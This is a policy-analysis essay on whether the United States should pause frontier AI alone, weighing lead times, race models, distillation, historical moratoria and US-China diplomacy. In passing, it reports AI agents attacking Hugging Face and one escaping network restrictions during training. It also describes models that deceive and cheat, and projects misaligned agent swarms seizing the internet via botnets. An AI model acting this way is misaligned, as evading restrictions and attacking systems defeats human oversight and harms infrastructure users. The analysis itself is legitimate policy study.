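| Fix | Time needed | Ready within a lead of four to seven months? | Who has to adopt it |
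|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard patch for one model | Weeks | Yes | The developer of that model |
| Hardening infrastructure against AI attacks | Months | Partly | The operators of domestic networks |
| A reliable method of alignment | Unknown, perhaps years | Probably not | Anyone who builds a dangerous system, at home or abroad |

Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable during the 18-day shutdown in June, so even a four-month lead leaves plenty of time for a patch. But a patch to one model doesn't make foreign models safer.

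Hardening vulnerable networks protects them against attacks from any country, and even a partial effort helps. Suppose a country has 1,000 vulnerable power, water and hospital networks and can repair 150 a month. It could repair them all with a seven-month lead, but only 600 with a four-month lead, and the other 400 would stay vulnerable.

Alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is much harder to fit into a lead of four to seven months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a worldwide halt until researchers can justify resuming, and says this could take decades. Anthropic's chief executive is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. If the United States halted alone, its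 lead would provide between a sixth and three-fifths of that extra time.

Amodei also worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, American developers would build agents capable of this between March and September 2027. If they stopped first, and Chinese developers built such agents four to seven months after the Americans would have, the danger would arrive between July 2027 and April 2028. Companies could repair many networks in the extra months, but researchers would be unlikely to solve alignment.

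Even a finished alignment method would help only if foreign developers used it. They have a reason to, since they would also suffer if they lost control of their AI. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that human-level AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. So whether they use the method probably depends on its cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing adds about 1% to the cost of training a model, which few companies would refuse to pay. But a company that was behind might skip an alignment method that doubled the cost.

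### What would people do with the time?

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would make alignment research worse. Researchers learn by trying ideas on real models, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. If the strongest models are off limits, researchers have to work on weaker ones, which may lack the faults that matter. These opponents say that before large language models, alignment researchers had little to experiment on and produced theories that turned out not to be very useful.

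This objection dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are different because they can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have plenty to study without building anything stronger. That is a good argument for a halt on training, but not for one that also forbids researchers to run existing models. Some faults may also appear only in more capable systems.

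OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried pauses. These were company decisions rather than national halts, but they give some idea of what developers do with extra time. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the industry's temporary slowdowns were "a good first step", but that companies needed to use the time for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing". Later that month, an agent got past OpenAI's network restrictions during training, and the company paused again, stopping work on its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

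On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities have moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has dealt with over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is also reviewing its training data and reinforcement learning tasks.

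Most of this work is hardening, which a company can do in six weeks. The alignment work has no obvious end, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, so the company loses less than six weeks of progress.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. But the company had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

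A national halt would have the same verification problem on a larger scale. A government can order companies to stop training, but unless it also asks for safety work and sends someone to check, engineers may sit idle or look for jobs abroad. Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside every frontier company would help. Anthropic has committed to admitting them, and OpenAI has said it will too. But Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has yet given evaluators the full access it promised.

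WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, the six-week delay amounts to between a ninth and a quarter of the national lead. Anthropic's American rivals are rarely more than a few months away, so they gain most from a pause by one company. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. A national order would have stopped OpenAI and Google as well, so only foreign developers would have gained.

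### When followers copy the leader

The arithmetic so far is based on foreign developers' usual pace, but they may slow down during a halt if part of that pace comes from distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives a company some of the stronger model's skill without having to work out how to produce it.

There is evidence that this copying happens on a large scale, although much of it comes from the companies that complain of being copied. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba alone exchanged about 1.7 million messages a day with Claude over three months. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told a Senate committee that in September 2025 the company barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, wherever they were based. Several Chinese laboratories reportedly continued to copy Claude after the ban.

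AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they rely on would be less capable. *America First*, a newsletter post, finds a tension in the usual case against acting alone. People who warn that China would overtake a slower United States sometimes also say that Chinese progress depends on American models, but if that dependence is strong, China can't easily overtake.

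Nobody seems to have measured how strong it is. Chhabra told the senators that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap, which suggests that even Anthropic doesn't think copying explains most of China's progress. Chinese developers also do their own research, and during a halt they could still read American papers that are already public.

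The effect on the timetable is easy to calculate. If foreign developers keep a fraction r of their usual pace, they need G/r months to close a gap of G months:

| Foreign pace during the halt | Time to close a gap of four to seven months |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 to 7 months |
| 75% | 5.3 to 9.3 months |
| 50% | 8 to 14 months |
| 25% | 16 to 28 months |

If foreign developers slowed to half their usual pace, the country could finish its hardening programme. There would be time for a three-year alignment project only if they slowed to between 11% and 19% of their usual pace, which is hard to believe of companies with their own chips and researchers.

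The table also assumes that copying stops on the first day, which depends on what the government halts. If it stops training but leaves Claude and GPT on sale, foreign developers can keep copying them and slow down only once they have caught up. Suppose they are five months behind, and the dangerous capability is another six months of normal progress beyond the best American model. At full pace they reach it in 11 months. If they drop to half pace after catching up, they need 5 + 12 = 17 months. If the government also stops supply and they drop to half pace at once, they need 22 months. But if the best American model is already dangerous, their reliance on copying doesn't delay them under a halt on training alone, because they can still reach that level by copying in five months.

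### Should a country save its lead for later?

A more serious objection to an early halt is that time is valuable, so the country should save it for when the systems are really dangerous. A country with a lead can stop and check a system without falling behind, but if it uses up that lead now, it won't be able to do so later.

A country with a six-month lead might expect dangerous systems in two years. If it halts now for six months and foreign developers keep their pace, it loses the lead. Eighteen months later, when the dangerous systems are expected, its companies are level with their rivals and can't pause for even a few weeks without falling behind. If the country had waited, it could have halted for six months at that point, when researchers could study the dangerous systems and knew what to fix.

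Amodei made a similar calculation in an interview with ChinaTalk, saying that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months, a quarter of its lead, on safety. A quarter of a four-to-seven-month lead is four to eight weeks. By that standard, Anthropic's six-week delay is about as long a delay as the United States could accept.

A lead can shrink even if a government puts off a halt to preserve it. In hacking, open models gained two or three months on the leading American ones between 2025 and July 2026, so the United States lost that much of its lead without halting anything. A government that always waits for a more dangerous moment may have no lead left when it comes. It may also fail to recognise the moment. WSOC-TV reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much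 of the increase to help from AI.

Developers may also make up some of the lost time after a halt ends by using the ideas and chips they accumulated during it. If they recover half of a six-month halt over the following year, they make 15 months of progress in 12. The dangerous systems then arrive three months later than they would have without the halt, but people have less time to react to each new model during that year.

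The longer a halt lasts, the more serious the worry about a sudden jump in capability afterwards. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it rises by about 18% in seven months and 16-fold in ten years. A jump is then a serious worry after a ten-year halt but a minor one after a seven-month halt, unless companies spend those months building far more data centres.

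The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested that the United States could halt first and use its lead to negotiate a wider halt with other countries, which partly avoids the question of slack. Diplomats would have to finish within the lead, but researchers could take as long as they need under the wider halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also calls for governments to build an "off switch" beforehand, meaning the monitoring, laws and institutions that a halt requires. Having these in place on the first day would leave more of the lead for negotiation. If the talks fail, though, the country will have used up its slack and may still have no fix.

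### What happens to a race when one side stops?

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out a simple model of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its level of care is the probability that the AI is safe. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds losing as bad as a catastrophe.

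Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a level of care s, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Racing is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower prefers to race if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

So the leader sets its level of care at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead (Δ) is 0.3 and enmity (e) is 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%.

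In this model, a temporary halt that only uses up the lead is harmful. If the leader resumes with its lead cut from 0.3 to 0.1, it can maintain a level of care of only 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 80%. But if there were only two teams and the leader stops for good, the other no longer has a rival and can be as careful as it likes, so the chance of catastrophe falls to zero.

With more than two teams, the effect of a permanent halt depends on the gap between the top two teams that remain. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and the leader stops, the gap between the top two shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and the risk doubles from 40% to 80%. If the capabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the leader's exit widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.5 and the risk falls from 80% to zero.

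An American halt doesn't clearly match either example. The front-runners are American companies a few months apart. If they all stopped, the new front-runners would be Chinese companies that may be just as close. In July's narrow hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were about a month apart. Beijing could restrain both of its companies but not an American rival, so the race might become calmer. But Chinese developers also feel pressure from one another. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote in September that if he slacked off, "other companies' models would develop all the same".

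There are signs that enmity between the two countries is high. Liu compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that President Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins". If enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a level of care of only 0.3, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%.

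The model leaves out what people might learn during a halt. Suppose researchers find a way to be equally careful while losing half as much speed, and everyone can use it. The leader can then maintain a level of care of 2Δ/e, as if its lead had doubled. If a halt uses up two-thirds of the lead, as in the fall from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader can still be as careful as before if the halt produces a fix that cuts the speed lost to care to a third of what it was. So a modest fix can justify giving up a small part of a lead, but only a very good one can justify giving up nearly all of it.

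*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) changes the model in two ways. Each country chooses only whether to pause or race, and it may consider losing control of AI worse than losing the race. Both countries pause if they both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. They may also both want to pause but each fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth outcome, the leader pauses while the other country races to close the gap. So a lone halt can be in the leader's own interest if it thinks its own racing adds enough risk. But this result rests on the leader's beliefs and doesn't show that its halt makes the world safer.

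### Does a halt favour less careful developers?

When a pause is voluntary, the companies that stop are likely to be the ones that worry most about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman raised this problem in a statement published a few hours after Amodei's announcement. They want the industry to agree on common safety rules because otherwise, according to UA.News, a cautious company would lose to competitors that disregard the risks. They also propose a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which companies could raise step by step as they proved they could handle the risks of the next level.

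A national halt avoids this problem at home because it stops careful and careless companies alike, but it may still shift work to less careful developers elsewhere. Researchers who dislike safety rules have the strongest reason to emigrate, and some could stay and work remotely on foreign computers. A secret laboratory would probably not invite outside testers. Companies might also design models that fall just below the legal limit, and enforcement would become harder as training hardware got cheaper.

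Supporters of a halt often reply that Silicon Valley is already one of the least regulated places in the world for AI. Opponents answer that if it stopped, every country that carried on would be laxer by comparison. Those countries would be laxer about pausing, but they can still have stricter rules on testing or release. Any country that wanted the displaced work would also need chips, and even China has only a small fraction of the American supply. Over a few months, a halt would probably eliminate much more American frontier work than it moved abroad, though over several years other countries could build the data centres to replace it.

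The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls stopping alone "unilateral disarmament" and says Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model to break into Taiwanese government websites. It argues for helping Americans find and fix vulnerabilities first. A halt on training doesn't prevent that, since defenders can keep using the models they have. They would fall behind only once attackers had better models, which is another reason for the government to finish hardening its networks while the US is still ahead.

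Fear of a rival can also make a government less careful with its own systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. For the same reason, a country that halted alone and watched its lead disappear over six months might restart in a hurry and drop precautions it had taken before.

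### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei doesn't want a national halt. In his September essay, he says pacing AI doesn't mean stopping training or technical progress. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

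Amodei wants to deal with China by slowing American development while lengthening the American lead. According to The New Indian Express, the September essay calls for chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security. It also sets out four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. Zvi says the second essay supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act, and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei suggests, particularly when judged by whether China could advance the frontier by itself.

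On timing alone, the two parts of this plan fit together, because a country that slows its rivals can pause for longer. If copying matters as much as Anthropic says, blocking it would add months to the pause with few drawbacks. The New Indian Express objects that in the race model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the other country stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Chip controls could still give the leader more time while the other country keeps racing.

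Amodei also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily. If each required wait delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese companies not at all, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three models. The lead would actually shrink more slowly, because American companies could keep working with older models and foreign developers would have to wait longer for anything new to copy.

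Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a halt on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026). His argument depends on a short lead being too valuable to risk, which some critics of Anthropic doubt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

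ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could put new AI capabilities into military use within weeks. It argues that technologies with many uses have historically spread through armies and economies much more slowly. If so, the United States would lose little military or economic power by falling a few months behind. But an AI system can escape during a test, before any army has adopted it. A short lead may therefore matter less for military power than for giving engineers time to check what they have built.

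## Will other countries follow, or can they be pressed to?

A country that stops its own AI developers gives up much less of its lead if its rivals stop too. Supporters of acting alone often hope that other countries will follow, since some country has to go first. A government can also press other countries to stop, for instance by refusing to sell chips to those that don't.

### How one halt could lead to another

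Other governments can learn something about the danger from a halt. A country that closes part of a profitable industry has presumably seen something alarming, and if it publishes its test results, others can run the same tests on their own models. Without the results, they learn much less. In June, by Anthropic's account, even the company received no detailed explanation of the order, so foreign governments had little reason to conclude that their own models were unsafe.

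Halting also shows that a government means what it says, because it requires a much larger sacrifice than calling for a slowdown. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leading country is sincerely afraid of its AI, and a 70% chance that it only wants others to slow down. If a sincere leader would certainly call for a slowdown and an insincere one would do so 80% of the time, hearing the call should raise the rival's estimate of sincerity only from 30% to 35%. If a sincere leader would halt half the time and an insincere one only 5% of the time, seeing a halt should raise it from 30% to 81%. The rival might still decide that the leader is sincere but mistaken about the danger.

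A rival that races mainly because it fears losing can relax a little once the leader stops. But the halt also gives the rival a chance to take customers, engineers and the lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A country in that position could see an American halt as an opportunity.

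The leader can make carrying on less attractive to the rival by stopping only if the rival stops too. Suppose first that the leader stops unconditionally. By carrying on, the rival would gain 10 units of profit and power and expect 6 units of harm from its own systems. It would come out 4 units ahead, so it carries on. Now suppose the leader will resume unless the rival stops. If both carry on, the rival gains only 3 units and expects 14 units of harm, 6 from its own systems and 8 from the leader's. It would be 11 units better off stopping. Even if it thought the harms were only a quarter as large, it would be 0.5 units better off stopping. A rival that sees no danger will carry on in either case.

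This offer relies on a threat to resume, which a government can't easily make if it switched off its AI because it feared losing control. The threat is more believable if the halt covers something less frightening, such as training the next model. It also helps if both sides move in small steps, perhaps stopping for 60 days at a time and renewing only if the other has also stopped.

President Kennedy made a successful offer of this kind on 10 June 1963, when he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such tests. They could detect one another's explosions in the air from far away, and the treaty allowed them to continue testing underground, so they could keep their weapons programmes.

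### When others followed and when they didn't

In aviation, a halt spread around the world in three days. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China and Indonesia grounded the model on 11 March, with China's regulator citing similarities between the crashes. Australia, Singapore, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft, said that day that it had no basis for grounding the model. It grounded the model the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data on the flight's path.

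The countries all faced the same hazard because their airlines flew the 737 MAX with the same faulty flight-control software. Most airlines could use other aircraft, and anyone could check on a flight-tracking website whether a country was keeping its promise. A grounding also protected a country's own passengers whether or not others joined, and regulators were all reacting to the same crash, so it is hard to tell how much China's example mattered. China had about a quarter of the world's 737 MAXs, so its decision probably put pressure on other countries, but many might have acted within days anyway.

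Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, a few months after Britain had proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons too, but in March 1971 it agreed to a treaty on biological weapons alone, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a far larger programme than the one Nixon had ended. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

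Nixon's decision did little to weaken the United States, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet leaders still saw military value in germs, and cheating was easy because the convention did not require routine inspections. The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly continuing their programme despite Nixon's halt.

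Nuclear testing offers a closer comparison, because the Soviet Union halted its tests twice and got different responses. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985 and offered to continue the moratorium into 1986 if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted to test new warheads, doubted that it could verify a ban, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and would lose little by pausing. Gorbachev still extended the moratorium several times, which gave the United States little reason to stop its own tests to secure a Soviet halt it already had. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the United States had carried out more than 20 tests.

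In October 1991, Gorbachev announced a new one-year moratorium on nuclear testing. Russia kept to it after the Soviet Union broke up, and France suspended its own tests in April 1992. The US Congress then passed a nine-month moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed into law on 2 October 1992. The law also banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. Britain had to stop too, because it used the American test site in Nevada.

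| Halt | What others did | Cost of joining | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China grounds the 737 MAX, March 2019 | Most regulators followed within days | Low, because airlines had other aircraft | Yes |
| United States renounces biological weapons, November 1969 | Treaty in 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke | Low for the United States, high for Soviet planners | Hardly at all |
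| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, August 1985 | The United States kept testing | High, because it wanted new warheads | Mostly |
| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, October 1991 | France and the United States followed in 1992, but China did not | Low for the United States, higher for China | Mostly |

The end of the Cold War explains more of the change between 1985 and 1991 than better verification does, because the United States then had much less use for new warheads. American scientists had already set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in 1986, with Soviet permission, during the first moratorium. China, which had carried out far fewer tests and was still modernising its weapons, continued testing until July 1996. France resumed in 1995 for a last series. So a moratorium was easier to accept for countries that had already learned most of what they needed from testing.

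This is discouraging for AI, where the United States would be asking China to stop before it had caught up. A developer that paused just after finishing a new model would also invite the suspicion that Gorbachev faced in 1985. The 737 MAX case suggests that a visible accident would persuade other countries more than one country's example would. But the accident would have to expose a defect shared by similar models, because a fault in one company's filter would give a foreign government no reason to suspend its own country's models.

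How easily other countries could verify an AI halt depends on what it covers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so, like a nuclear test, it is relatively hard to hide. Research into more efficient training methods is much easier to hide, as is a company's use of a downloaded model for its own staff.

### China's answer to a proposal

Nobody knows how China would respond to an American halt, because the United States has not tried a general one. But China's government did respond in September 2026 to a call by American executives to slow down. Two days after Amodei published his essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

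ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the Chinese reply as an answer to the measures in Amodei's plan that would hold China back, such as tighter chip controls. China therefore rejected a plan in which America would slow down and China would stay behind, which is different from an offer for both countries to stop.

Chinese commentators also doubted that the Americans were sincere. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no company will actually slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps running. His doubt is reasonable, since those who called for a slowdown gave up very little by doing so. Companies have since paused some training, which weakens Ma's prediction, but the US government has not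 ordered any of them to stop.

China's government does take some of the same dangers seriously. The day after his first remarks, Guo said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main forum. Chinese regulators had just published a new version of their AI safety framework. In it, they warn that AI could make cyberattacks easier to carry out on a large scale and call for monitoring whether AI is advancing beyond people's ability to control it, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. But senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not argued for slowing down, and the government sees AI as a source of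 growth and power.

The US government rejected a halt as well. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the country would lose its competitive edge to China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, Qi reports. President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that fears of AI taking over were "a hoax", according to Mint. American officials said they couldn't stop because of China, while Chinese commentators treated talk of slowing down as a way to hold China back. An actual halt, with an offer to continue it if China joined, would test both claims.

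### What the November talks produced

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 28 September, Guo said China was willing to continue the exchanges, which he described as a pathway towards "AI for good and for all" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

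An incident channel could help a halt spread, because the country that stopped could use it to explain what had gone wrong. It could also keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considers a case where an escaped AI agent gets into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how the country it came from would convince the other that this wasn't deliberate.

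Paul Triolo, the consultant who expected customers to look beyond American models after the June order, told VOA that for the channel to do this, each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

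Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The main result on AI seems to have been an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use it. Bessent announced this on American television the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said it wouldn't affect competition between the two countries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

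Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or of when the two governments would negotiate them. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. These positions are compatible if he means an agreement between the two governments with no international regulator above them, but that would still be much less than a matching halt.

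The talks may also get harder. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips that were allegedly diverted to China. She said Chinese officials could see the American government fighting internally and didn't know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

American policy could change too. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. VOA reports that after Meta's chief AI officer published an essay on the risk of losing control of AI, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. Her post alone doesn't show what the new majority will do.

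### Does the June order show that a moratorium is possible?

Two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that the controls suggest a worldwide halt to AI development is possible (*Trump’s Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible*, 2026).

The order is good evidence that governments can stop a frontier model. Under a president who opposes strict regulation, the US government sent a single letter, and one of the world's leading AI companies withdrew its best models within hours. The government could presumably send similar letters to OpenAI and Google. Since American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, the government could stop most frontier development without any other country's help.

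An international moratorium also needs China to stop, and the order is little evidence of whether it would. The order restricted access to finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones. It also applied only to foreigners, so it did not work as a signal of shared danger, and a Chinese official could reasonably read it as an attempt to keep a valuable technology from China.

### Can the United States use chips as pressure?

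If other countries won't follow willingly, the United States can try to limit what they build. Most advanced AI chips depend on American designs or technology, and the US government requires licences to export them to China. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is the H200, which Bessent calls "second tier".

On 16 November, the Commerce Department extended the controls to data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies rent chips they can't buy. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, CNA reports, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Chinese developers may therefore still be able to rent chips in these countries unless other rules stop American companies from renting to them.

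Closing the rental market could noticeably reduce leakage. In the earlier example, Chinese companies could serve about 6% of American companies' displaced customers with the computing power they freed up at home, and about 12% if they could rent the same amount again in South-East Asia. An effective rental ban would bring the share back to about 6% and leave Chinese developers less computing power for training.

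But chip controls weaken as China makes its own chips. GLM-5.2, which gained the most attention during the June shutdown, was reportedly trained on Huawei chips. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Bessent says Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, and thinks they are probably many years behind. If he is right, controls can still hold back China's most ambitious models. But threatening to withhold the H200 won't persuade China's government, because Chinese companies hardly buy it.

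China can also retaliate. When the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in motors and electronics. Both sides then shelved their measures. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the new rule on overseas data centres. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further and restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. One analyst told CNA that this was probably a "pretty big red line" for China.

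Such restrictions also need help from allies. The Dutch company ASML makes advanced chipmaking machines. The Dutch foreign minister says his country should decide its own export controls and Congress should not pass the American bill, according to a report citing the South China Morning Post.

Chip controls can make China less likely to follow a US halt. China's foreign ministry calls them "economic coercion", and a halt with tighter controls would look like the plan it rejected in September. The United States could instead offer to lift the controls if China stopped training, but the chips would make it easier for China to break the agreement. Tariff cuts would be a safer reward because they don't speed up training, and the two governments are already negotiating cuts on $30 billion of trade.

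### The data-centre bill's export ban

The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop the construction of new data centres in the United States and put pressure on other countries. It would ban exports of computing hardware, including AI chips, to any country without similar legal protections for workers, the environment and AI safety, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news article on the website of Sanders's Senate office. The article names China as one of the countries affected.

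The moratorium might drive American companies to build overseas, and the ban would partly prevent that. A company could not ship American chips to a new data centre in a country that failed the test, but it could still build in a country that passed, or try to buy chips made elsewhere. Trump opposes the moratorium, but he said in November that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reports, although the chip rule his government had just issued exempts them.

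The bill has a clear advantage over ordinary chip controls because a country can escape the ban by changing its laws. But it doesn't require countries to halt AI development, so a government could pass AI safety rules and keep building frontier models under them. Another might accept strict AI safety rules but refuse American demands on labour or the environment, and lose access to chips for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Allies without the required laws would also face the ban, which could make them less willing to help enforce controls on China.

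Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), and the House version followed on 24 June (Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January. The Democratic majorities may improve its chances there, but Trump would probably veto it.

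The sponsors also point to executives who say they would slow down if others did. According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down. A government can order every company at home to stop, but meeting Hassabis's condition also takes an agreement with China and a way to check that China keeps it.

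### A treaty that caps training

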